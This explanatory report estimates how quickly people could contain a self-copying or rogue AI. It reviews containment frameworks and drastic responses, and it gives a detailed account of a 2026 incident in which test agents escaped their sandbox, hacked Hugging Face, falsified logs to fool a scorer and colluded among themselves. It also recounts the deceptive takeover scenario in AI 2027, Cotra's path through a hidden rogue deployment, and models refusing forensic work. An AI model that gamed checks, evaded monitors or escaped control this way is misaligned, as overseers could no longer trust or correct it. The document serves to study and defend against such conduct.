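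Moore and colleagues also describe a version that stops spreading after ten minutes and lies dormant on more than 75,000 machines, ready to do harm later. Just identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and investigators might never have found many of the infected machines. Nothing would have been lost at first, and in principle people could still have removed every copy, but they would have had no way to know whether any remained.

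All these versions could have had the same doubling time, which determines how long people have to prevent infection. Whether people can reverse an infection depends on what the program does once it arrives and how well it hides.

### How an AI model differs from a worm

Slammer was 376 bytes long, about the size of a short paragraph. An AI model with 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make it up, takes up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending one copy would take 80 minutes over a connection of 100 megabits per second, which a good server had in 2003. Compression and faster connections shorten this, but the copy then needs a machine powerful enough to run it.

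The largest models need expensive chips, whose owners tend to notice unauthorized use. An AI could rent computers instead, but it would need money and an account that stayed open. It would also have to keep its access through repairs, password changes and restarts. Meeting each of these requirements would slow its spread and leave traces such as bills, large transfers and unexplained electricity use.

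The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks the abilities an AI would need to copy itself, such as obtaining computing power on its own. In late 2025 the institute found that several of these abilities were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments, and that models did better at the early steps than the later ones. The evidence has since become stronger. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports tests in which AI models copied themselves from computer to computer without human help. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, think small models may be months away from doing so on household devices.

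Zhou and Freeman, who work at the AI company Anthropic, expect such a replicator to take days to double. With a doubling time of three days, growing from 100 machines to 37,500 would take nearly 26 days instead of Slammer's 73 seconds, which would give companies and governments time for a substantial response.

They also expect it to be hard to shut down because there would be no central machine to switch off. *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company's advice to make systems harder to infect but also to prepare for a world in which replicators are "here to stay." This AI spreads about 30,000 times more slowly than Slammer did, but people might never get rid of it.

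One reason is that an AI can adapt. Every copy of Slammer sent the same kind of message through the same channel, so one simple filter worked everywhere. A capable model could change its behavior when people blocked it. It could also work out how to use an unfamiliar device, which Zhou and Freeman cite as a difference from ordinary malicious software. Slammer ran out of vulnerable machines after about ten minutes, but an AI that kept finding new weaknesses would have no such fixed limit. The response would also take longer, because a countermeasure that worked in the first week might fail in the third.

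The models best able to adapt are currently also the hardest to hide. A large model needs powerful computers that somebody is paying for, while a model small enough to run on a television box makes more mistakes. This trade-off gives people some protection, but that protection shrinks as small models improve.

### Drastic options for a worldwide emergency

If a dangerous AI had already spread around the world, closing accounts and cleaning computers one at a time might not be enough. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research institute RAND, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice. It assumes an AI that poses an imminent threat to human well-being and the survival of the government, and that can keep running without human maintenance. It covers only options with global reach, leaving out local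 measures such as cutting the power to a data center.

The quickest option would be to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics connected to them. The effect on the ground would be almost immediate, but one explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The atmosphere would need time to recover between explosions, but how much is unknown.

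Even then, many computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to about a tenth of its outside strength, and large data centers may be among the better protected. Nobody can find out how much equipment would fail without setting off a pulse. The pulse would be fairly certain to seriously damage the power grids people depend on, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. An AI with backups or shielded robots could recover while people were still trying to restore their electricity.

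Shutting down the internet would destroy less, but it would be slower and probably incomplete. One approach is to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organizations that run its main servers are based in the United States, so the US government might be able to act quickly. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups might keep working for a day. An AI that had stored the numerical addresses would not need to look them up.

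The government could also try to make the largest network companies stop routing traffic. If nearly all of them stopped at once, almost the entire internet would become unreachable, but most of them are probably outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the networks would be even harder, because they meet at more than 1,500 exchange points and there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but that nobody could complete a physical shutdown in any reasonable time.

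All of this would interfere with banks, emergency services and industrial controls, and the AI would remain on every machine it had reached. People would have to organize its removal without the internet.

Vermeer's other option is to release AI tools against the rogue system. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed, while a "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI and delete it. These tools might spread as fast as their target, and they would do less damage to infrastructure than a pulse or a shutdown. A hunter could also use entire data centers, while the rogue AI would have to run on whatever computers it could find.

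Nobody has shown that AI tools built to hunt a rogue AI would work against a capable one. They would need advanced hacking abilities, and the restrictions that kept a hunter under human control might leave it too weak to defeat the rogue AI. If those restrictions failed, people would have to remove the hunter too. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the alternatives, but still highly speculative.

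Vermeer concludes that existing methods are unlikely to be reliable, which makes prevention more important. This conclusion depends heavily on the kind of AI being fought. Several of the objections to an internet shutdown assume an AI clever enough to find its own routes around the damage. A small model running on television boxes might not manage that, so a partial shutdown could hold it back for weeks. But no government would shut down the internet over infected television boxes unless the boxes were doing a great deal of harm.

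Vermeer also recommends that countries plan together before a crisis, since there would be no time for long negotiations during one. With agreements in place, they could take many smaller actions at once instead of relying on one country to do something enormous. Some work would still have to wait for the attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants who had to advise the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents found they needed to establish who was responsible before they could shape an international response.

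### Containing an AI and getting rid of it

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from cases in which it would be impossible. People need a response plan for the costly cases, and they can best address the impossible ones by changing conditions beforehand so that recovery becomes possible, though still very costly. For example, engineers could build robots that stop working unless a facility under human control regularly renews their authorization. Power stations could keep physical shutdown controls that hacking cannot override.

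Gruetzemacher divides the response into containment and threat neutralization. Containment stops the AI from growing or acting freely by cutting off things it depends on, such as data centers, networks, robots, factories and electricity, but the AI may survive. Neutralization eliminates the remaining threat before people reconnect everything, because otherwise the surviving copies could resume from roughly where they were.

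Successful containment stops the growth that would otherwise use up the time left to respond, but society bears losses each day that containment lasts. Those losses are smallest if containment begins soon after an escape. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window," a short period in which a capable AI has begun to operate independently but still relies on computers that people can identify. Disconnecting a few machines might then be enough. A swarm of weaker agents on consumer devices would be hard to eradicate.

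The framework allows responses at three levels of severity. The lowest disrupts at most one data center. The middle level includes shutting down networks or regional computing services, and the highest includes widespread power cuts that could affect billions of people. Gruetzemacher proposes moving up a level when the damage from the incident roughly equals the damage the stronger response would cause.

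That rule works badly if officials apply it to the damage they have already seen. Suppose the total damage doubles every three days and a shutdown takes nine days to authorize and carry out. If officials start when the damage equals the cost of the shutdown, it will be eight times that cost by the time the shutdown takes effect. Dormant copies would not trigger the rule at all, because they would cause no damage until they became active. Officials would have to compare the cost of acting with the damage they expected. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before anyone orders the most drastic measures, and reaching it also takes time.

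For accidental failures, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading in a crash. For an AI that resists control, Gruetzemacher recommends a series of deliberate steps, each requiring higher authorization than the last. These steps would suit a replicator that doubled every few days, but they would be useless against a hostile AI that spread like Slammer, which could reach most of its targets before anyone had met to discuss a response. Gruetzemacher accepts automatic measures with very high thresholds in some extreme cases, but a false alarm at the highest level could cut off power to hospitals.

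A distributed AI is difficult to get rid of. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* points out that nobody can contain a spreading agent at a single point, so people would have to disable every copy.

People would not have to remove every copy at once. Suppose an AI is on a million devices and its copies would double every three days if left alone, but removal alone would halve them every two days. Together, the two effects would halve the number of copies about every six days, and none would be left after roughly four months. If removal halved the number only every four days, the copies would still double every 12 days, even with people disinfecting huge numbers of devices.

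This calculation treats all copies as equally easy to find, but a copy on a forgotten device that nobody updates might last for years and restart the spread. Gruetzemacher expects an AI that anticipated containment to try to leave dormant copies behind. The surest remedy in the framework is to keep some containment measures in place indefinitely, or to replace the affected computers and network equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage was already close to threatening human survival. It would be possible, though extraordinarily expensive, so some infections that seem permanent might be removable if people were willing to pay for new equipment.

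### How much time a higher cost buys

People have more time to stop a self-copying AI if they are willing to accept more disruption. Suppose they can detect the AI once it is on 100 devices, and the number of infected devices doubles every three days. If they will only clean devices individually, they might be able to cope with 10,000 infections, which gives them about 20 days. If they will also disconnect whole networks, they might cope with a million, which gives them about 40 days. If they will also replace equipment on a national scale, they might cope with 100 million, which gives them about 60 days.

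The capacities are invented, but the pattern follows from the formula. Each hundredfold increase in the size of infection that people can handle adds 20 days. At Slammer's speed, it would add 56 seconds. Making huge sacrifices therefore gives people useful time against a slow replicator but almost none against a very fast one, unless they have decided in advance to let the response start automatically.

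Gruetzemacher argues that leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if their countries had stockpiled food and medicine and arranged backup power. Such preparations would also let containment last longer. A country that could manage without the internet for a month would have that long to look for hidden copies, while one whose hospitals and food deliveries began to fail after three days would have to reconnect with most of the search still to do.

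## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Both companies later published detailed timelines, which make it possible to measure how long it took to notice, understand and stop the agents. Nobody has yet had to contain an AI that was spreading across the world's computers, so any estimate of how long that would take is partly guesswork.

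### Why the agents did it

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that accompanied the technical report, that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and they rarely gave up. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for a way around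 the task.

The agents discovered that they could leave notes for each other on an internal server that supplied them with software, and they used it as a kind of message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

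Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, so they didn't simply submit them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to learn how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed without the break-in by submitting the answers they already had.

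Agents often recognized in their written reasoning that attacking another company was outside their task, and some refused to take part. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack joined in, partly because they were inclined to help other agents.

### Warning signs from May to July

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
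| May 12–13 | An agent leaves a note asking for a missing file. Other agents find such notes and start writing their own. |
| About May 26 | An internal team notices an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop. |
| July 5 | After the agents overload the server, staff find that agents had taken control of it. They take it offline and start rebuilding it. |
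| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| July 8–13 | Agents regain internet access and attack Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| July 19 | A new alert leads staff to start stopping the tests. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and begins containment. |
| July 23 | OpenAI has shut down all known workloads using this family of models. |
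| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family. |

The first message, on May 12, is a more reasonable starting point for measuring the warning time than April 20, when an agent wrote a file that appears in the server's records. That file alone would have meant little to anyone who saw it.

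The agents first extracted secrets from one of Hugging Face's production machines at 04:38 UTC on July 11. Stopping the tests at any time before then would have prevented the break-in.

| Warning sign | Days until the break-in (July 11) | Days until containment (July 20) |
|---|---|---|
| First message, May 12 | 60 | 69 |
| First internal observation, about May 26 | 46 | 55 |
| Alert, June 27 | 14 | 23 |
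| Outage investigation, July 5 | 6 | 15 |
| Alert, July 19 | Already 8 days too late | About 1 |

OpenAI had 46 days to act after its staff first saw something wrong, but it contained the agents nine days too late to prevent the break-in. The response to the July 19 alert was much faster, but by then the attack on Hugging Face was over, so the response could only limit the damage inside OpenAI.

The 55-day figure might seem unfair because the agents that the internal team noticed in May may not have run on the model that led the attack. In its talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI said it started training a new "highly persistent" model on June 11, according to the chronology in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). If that model led the attack, stopping the May agents would not have been enough.

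However, the new model trained while the message board and the route to the internet were still available. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, which probably made them more likely to think of using the message board later. A thorough response in May might therefore have prevented the model from learning to improvise in this way. If May seems too early a starting point, the response still took 23 days from June 27, when the alert concerned the same test that led to the attack.

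A delay that long would matter more against a growing threat. The self-copying AI described earlier doubled every three days and left people a window of nearly 26 days. A 23-day response would be barely in time, and a 55-day response would be about a month too late.

### Where the time went

No one at OpenAI noticed the agents' behavior for about the first 14 of the 69 days between the first message and containment. Understanding the behavior and deciding to stop the tests took nearly all of the other 55.

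Staff moved quickly once they decided to act. On July 5 they had a rebuilt server online about five and a half hours after opening a security incident. On July 19 they began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert, including the time spent investigating it.

The June 27 alert is the clearest example of a delay in deciding. The monitoring tool had worked, and the on-call staff correctly found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but they advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI's report gives no reason for this. One likely explanation is that the activity came from a test of hacking ability, where people expect agents to try to break into things, so a real escape can easily look like the test working properly.

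Agents had taken control of the server a day before that alert, and they kept it for more than a week. Staff discovered this only because the agents made so many requests that the server failed. More careful agents might have kept control for longer.

The response on July 5 was a partial shutdown. Staff took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. The next day, they reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. This fixed one flaw but did not stop the agents from looking for others. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began around 21:00 UTC on July 7, and agents were back on the internet about three hours later.

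Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. One team had seen the messages and the internet access in May, and the on-call staff had identified the message board in June. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the board or understand why the messages mattered. Rebuilding the server deleted the messages only as a side effect. OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the summary published the same day that they "should have."

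On July 19, by contrast, staff started stopping the tests before they knew how serious the incident was or had connected it to the attack on Hugging Face. Two days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker had used them.

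Even a response within hours gave the agents time to gain more access. Between the July 19 alert and the first move to stop the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of one of OpenAI's machines and created a new administrator account. The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used them to interfere with monitoring, but an AI that wanted to stay hidden would have had good reason to try.

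Shutting everything down took longer than the initial containment. OpenAI found the last known version nine days after containment began and six days after it thought it had shut down the whole family. These were its own models, running on systems it controlled. Finding copies hidden on other people's computers would be much harder.

### Whether an earlier alarm would have helped

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team by early on July 10, more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face and about nine days before the alert that led to the shutdown. The system uses AI to read a model's written reasoning and actions and flag signs of cheating, deception or unauthorized access. OpenAI was already monitoring much of its training and internal coding work this way, but not these tests.

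A day's notice would have been enough if staff had responded as they did on July 19, but the agents would still have broken in if staff had responded as they did on June 27. The estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident and improving its monitors' ability to recognize the behavior. The agents also made monitoring easy by writing openly about what they were doing. One described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" before deciding that the goal was to find a solution.

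OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On June 27, the default was apparently to let the run continue unless staff had a reason to stop it.

This rule would have stopped the June run if the alert had counted as severe, because staff knew the alert was real. It may not have counted as severe, since the people who investigated it were content to let the run continue. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on which behaviors staff must escalate, and it eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown.

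Automatic shutdowns are much easier to justify during a test than in a worldwide emergency, because pausing one test by mistake only wastes some computing time and annoys a few researchers. A company can therefore tolerate many false alarms if it acts while the problem is still confined to a test. Acting late disrupted OpenAI's work considerably more. It paused part of the training of its latest models, moved staff to security and safety work, and at the end of August still had its largest planned run of that kind on hold.

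### How Hugging Face detected the attack

Hugging Face had less warning than OpenAI and responded faster. It published its own chronology, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), staff reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between July 9 and July 13, 44% of them on July 11. The last was at 14:14 UTC on July 13, after the security team had cut off network access.

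That was about 58 hours after the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's machines. The agents had taken less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face was much faster than OpenAI but much slower than the agents.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with detecting the attack. A language model sorts through the company's security warnings, and several warnings together revealed the intrusion. But the later chronology, as noze describes it, shows that several security systems had produced warnings during the attack that nobody put together in time, and that the alerts did not get the priority they should have had.

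The attack also took place mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI's alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came on weekends too, although there is no evidence that this slowed its response.

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, and it estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. But the first models it tried refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, and now advises other organizations to have a model they can run themselves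 ready before an emergency.

Hugging Face also had an easier decision to make. An intruder in its production systems was obviously unwelcome, and nobody there had reason to think the intrusion might be part of an approved test. The company could lock the intruder out without knowing who was behind the attack.

The biggest setback to the attack probably came from luck rather than from anyone's response. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the attack's most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them, but they don't know what it was. This happened a day and a half before Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents, and eight days before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

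Even after those agents were stopped, others could continue what they had started. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of OpenAI's server.

### What the outside researchers could check

The independent investigation supports the account of what the agents did much better than the account of how OpenAI responded. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, which excludes the observation in May and the response on July 19. Nearly all the evidence the researchers reviewed dated from July 7 or later, and OpenAI's own investigation was outside the scope. The intervals of 55 days, 23 days and one day therefore depend on OpenAI's chronology, although the company had little incentive to invent early warnings that it had missed.

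Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They didn't want to discourage AI companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and they acknowledge that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

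The investigation also shows how hard it would be to understand such an incident while it was happening. The researchers had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, most of them very long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to do much of the reading. It made errors that took the researchers some time to catch, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. They estimate this analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing.

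Even then, they thought until their third visit that "PHASEONE," a term that appeared throughout the messages, referred to a stage of one of the agents' projects. It was part of the names of two agents, one that had started the main message board and another that had organized much of the work that followed. An official deciding within a day whether to shut everything down would have had much less time to find this out.

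### Differences from a takeover attempt

The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they were seeking lasting power. They collected credentials and access that they thought the group might find useful later, as an AI seeking power might also do, but they showed little interest in fighting the people who shut them out. When Hugging Face cut off access, one agent guessed that the service was overloaded or under maintenance and decided to wait.

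The agents also did little to hide from human investigators. At least 20% of the agents in the sample showed clear interest in altering the records of their own work, and about 7% of the records contained some falsified entries. In every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. The falsified entries that the researchers found were small and obvious tests, although they might have missed less obvious ones.

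The agents wrote down their plans, crashed a server and exchanged tens of thousands of messages on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI still took 55 days to contain them after its staff first noticed a problem. A system trying to avoid detection would presumably leave fewer signs, and they would be harder to interpret.

Most of the harm was also reversible. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and found no tampering with its public models, datasets or software. According to noze, the agents gained access to five datasets containing solutions to cybersecurity tests and read an internal database without changing it. Forlini quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's chronology, as saying that the agent made every destructive request to the company's cloud services as a simulation, which changes nothing. Nobody can undo the copying of private data,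 but both companies recovered.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot," a term for a harmful but recoverable event that shows a larger danger is real. Because the harm was recoverable, the company still had a chance to change its monitoring and its rules for stopping tests after missing the deadline by nine days. Those changes might make its next response much faster, but no agents have yet tried to defeat them.

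## Takeover by way of an AI company and those who rely on it

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had to steal their access, and they lost most of it once people noticed. An AI could keep its access much longer if people had granted it. A company might first let the AI write code and later let it design its own successor. Ministers might come to rely on its advice, and generals might connect it to their weapons.

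Each of these decisions is a deployment, in which people put an AI system to work on a real task. Deployment limits how fast this kind of takeover can happen, because an AI can only seize things it has access to. A system that only exchanges messages with a few hundred engineers doesn't command an army until somebody connects it to one or officers start doing whatever it recommends.

People can refuse or reverse these steps, which should make the window longer than in a covert strike. But each deployment that goes well gives people a reason to approve the next one, and switching the system off becomes more disruptive as they grow more dependent on it.

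### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) is the most detailed story of such a takeover. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its five writers, had argued in 2020 that the point of no return could come years before the takeover. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI models do a growing share of its research, and DeepCent, a Chinese rival a few months behind. The writers considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

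The story has two endings, which split at a vote in October 2027. People lose control in the "race" ending.

| Date in the story | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | OpenBrain's safety team finds that a model called Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. |
| September 2027 | Researchers find signs that a later model, Agent-4, is working against them, and circulate a memo. |
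| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. |
| November 2027 | OpenBrain starts using Agent-5, which Agent-4 has secretly designed to protect Agent-4's interests, and gives it more autonomy. |
| December 2027 | Senior members of Congress, Cabinet officials and military leaders begin to rely on Agent-5. |
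| 2028 | OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. The military brings it into weapons and planning, and it directs the building of new factories. |
| Mid-2030 | The AI that has replaced Agent-5 kills almost everyone. |

The window opens in September, when researchers notice that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety tasks, as if the model had been deliberately doing that work badly. Probes of its internals also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The January finding is too early a starting point because it showed only that Agent-2 might survive an escape and gave no sign that it would try to escape. Counting from January would make the window almost a year long.

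*AI 2027* gives December 2027 as probably people's last real chance to keep control of their future. That leaves at most four months between warning and irreversibility. The killing starts about two and a half years later, after most diseases have become curable and people have come to trust the AI more with each week that passes quietly.

The window may end later than December. In that month, Agent-5 decides against an open coup because people could probably still switch it off. The officials who would have to give that order are losing their independent judgment, since they take advice from Agent-5 for hours a day. But they have only just started doing so, and in the story a few more months pass before Agent-5 knows everything important that happens in the US government. By mid-2028 the authorities almost always accept its recommendations, and the monitoring no longer works at all. If a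 government could recover from a few months of bad advice, the window might end in mid-2028 instead, which would make it about ten months long.

The length of the window also depends on how fast AI improves in the story. The writers thought that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they described. If everything else sped up or slowed down by the same factor, a four-month window would last anywhere from about 24 days to 20 months.

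### A decision by two votes

In the race ending, people mostly react quickly. OpenBrain's researchers understand the danger within weeks, and the committee meets the next month. It votes to continue because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. OpenBrain then makes a few quick fixes, including some retraining. The warning signs disappear, but Agent-4 is as hostile as before and is now more careful.

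In the other ending, the committee has the same evidence, but two of its ten members vote differently and it decides 6–4 to slow down. Staff lock the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate. They ask isolated earlier versions the same questions about Agent-4's research, and the versions, no longer able to coordinate, tell contradictory lies. The contradictions persuade the company's leaders to shut Agent-4 down and return to older models. The whole response takes about a month, so it fits inside the window.

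The safer model that OpenBrain builds to replace Agent-4 speeds up AI research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, while DeepCent keeps catching up.

It may also be too easy. In reply to critics, one of the writers suggested that the committee could decide out of Agent-4's sight and act before Agent-4 could react. A reader pointed out that locking the memory would take planning, coding and testing, and that Agent-4 ran the company's cybersecurity. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a later variant of the story, explores what might happen if Agent-4 resisted. It also gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind, which would make any pause look harder to justify.

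Agent-4 has good reason to stay where it is until someone tries to stop it. AI 2027 treats escape from a data center as possible but not the most likely course, because people would eventually notice, and an AI that everyone trusts can expect to receive more power anyway. The main difference from the self-copying AI described earlier is that Agent-4, the most dangerous system in the scenario, spends the whole window working on computers whose location everyone knows.

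### What people outside the company can see

OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself for most of 2027. In January, the only people who know what Agent-2 can do are the team that built it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and Chinese spies. The company has promised to share models with the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it takes "deployment" to mean release outside the company. The institute therefore learns nothing about the best models while OpenBrain keeps them internal.

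The public first hears of Agent-4 through the October leak, about a month after the researchers wrote their memo, so the public's window between warning and irreversibility is about a month shorter than the researchers'. If nobody had leaked the memo, the public might have had no window at all, because the quick fixes hid the warning signs and by December people were enjoying the boom.

Congress responds to the leak by issuing subpoenas, which is fast by its standards. But the committee, on which Congress has no seat, votes that same month.

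Outsiders also learned last about the July 2026 incident, which Hugging Face announced about 51 days after OpenAI's staff first saw something wrong. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, acknowledges that outsiders cannot currently see what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to what its own risk teams have.

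Evaluators may not be able to publish what a company shows them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing.

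Anthropic said it made the removals to keep other developers from speeding up. That concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to automate AI research would help anyone trying to do it. Unfortunately, a government could have used the same details to work out how much time it had left.

### Cotra's path from a hidden group of agents

In August 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July break-in, described a related path to takeover. It begins with a rogue deployment, a group of AI agents running on a company's computers without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them.

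The agents interfere with the systems meant to find and remove them. The company suspects nothing and keeps training better models, which the agents recruit. Each new generation helps hide and enlarge the group. As the company hands more of its work to its models, the group gradually gains control of both the company's operations and the AI it develops next. By then, governments and militaries may depend entirely on those models, which would let the group take power by force.

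Cotra wrote that the July incident felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full takeover. Another jump of that size might lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden group running. Cotra also expected agents to be capable of setting up such a group within six months, or by about February 2027. Some readers took this as a forecast of a takeover in six months. Cotra then clarified that the six months apply only to agents' ability to take the first step, not to whether they will take it. Cotra gave no dates for the later steps.

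METR had already studied that first step, assessing models in February and March 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR found that these models had the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments inside the companies that built them, but could not have avoided detection indefinitely.

On Cotra's path, the company's own staff can remove the group while their monitoring still works and their newest models are still honest. After that, a government could cut the power to the company's data centers, if it knew that it should. It could do this until it can no longer manage without the models or has let them run its armed forces. The company could lose its ability to stop the takeover years before the government does.

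The company's best chance of finding the group comes early. If its monitors have a 20% chance of discovering the group in any month, the group has only about a 7% chance of staying hidden for a year. If the monthly chance of discovery starts at 20% but halves every month as the agents weaken the monitors, the group's chance of staying hidden for the year rises to about 65%, and nearly all of the risk of discovery falls in the first three months. An extra person reading the logs in the first month would then help far more than a large investigation in the tenth.

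A rogue deployment would be easier to recognize than Agent-4's hostility. In *AI 2027*, the company has approved everything Agent-4 does, and people argue about what it is thinking. Nobody would have approved a hidden group of agents, so discovering one should settle most of the argument. It might not, though, because in the July incident OpenAI's on-call staff found agents using a forbidden message board and let the test continue.

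Cotra's path also requires agents that want the group to last. The July agents wanted to pass a test, and one reader suggested that they hid information and influenced the evaluator only because doing so helped them pass. On this view, agents would have no use for a group that outlived their task. Cotra's strongest evidence against this view is that some agents volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help other agents. Their projects also continued after individual agents had stopped running. This shows that agents can keep a shared project going without any one of them benefiting from it, although the project was not a plan to take over a company.

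### How much work one company has handed over

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on how much of an AI company's work its own models now do. It estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic uses a scale of automation from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On this scale, AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

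To produce these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated each category was. There is no sign that Claude distorted the ratings. But a company that wants to know whether its model is quietly gaining influence would be wise not to rely on that model for all of the measurement.

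AI also does most of the supervising. In August, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automatic system blocked about one in 47,000 of them before the agent could act. Another system reviews finished work and picks out about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which about 50 reach a person.

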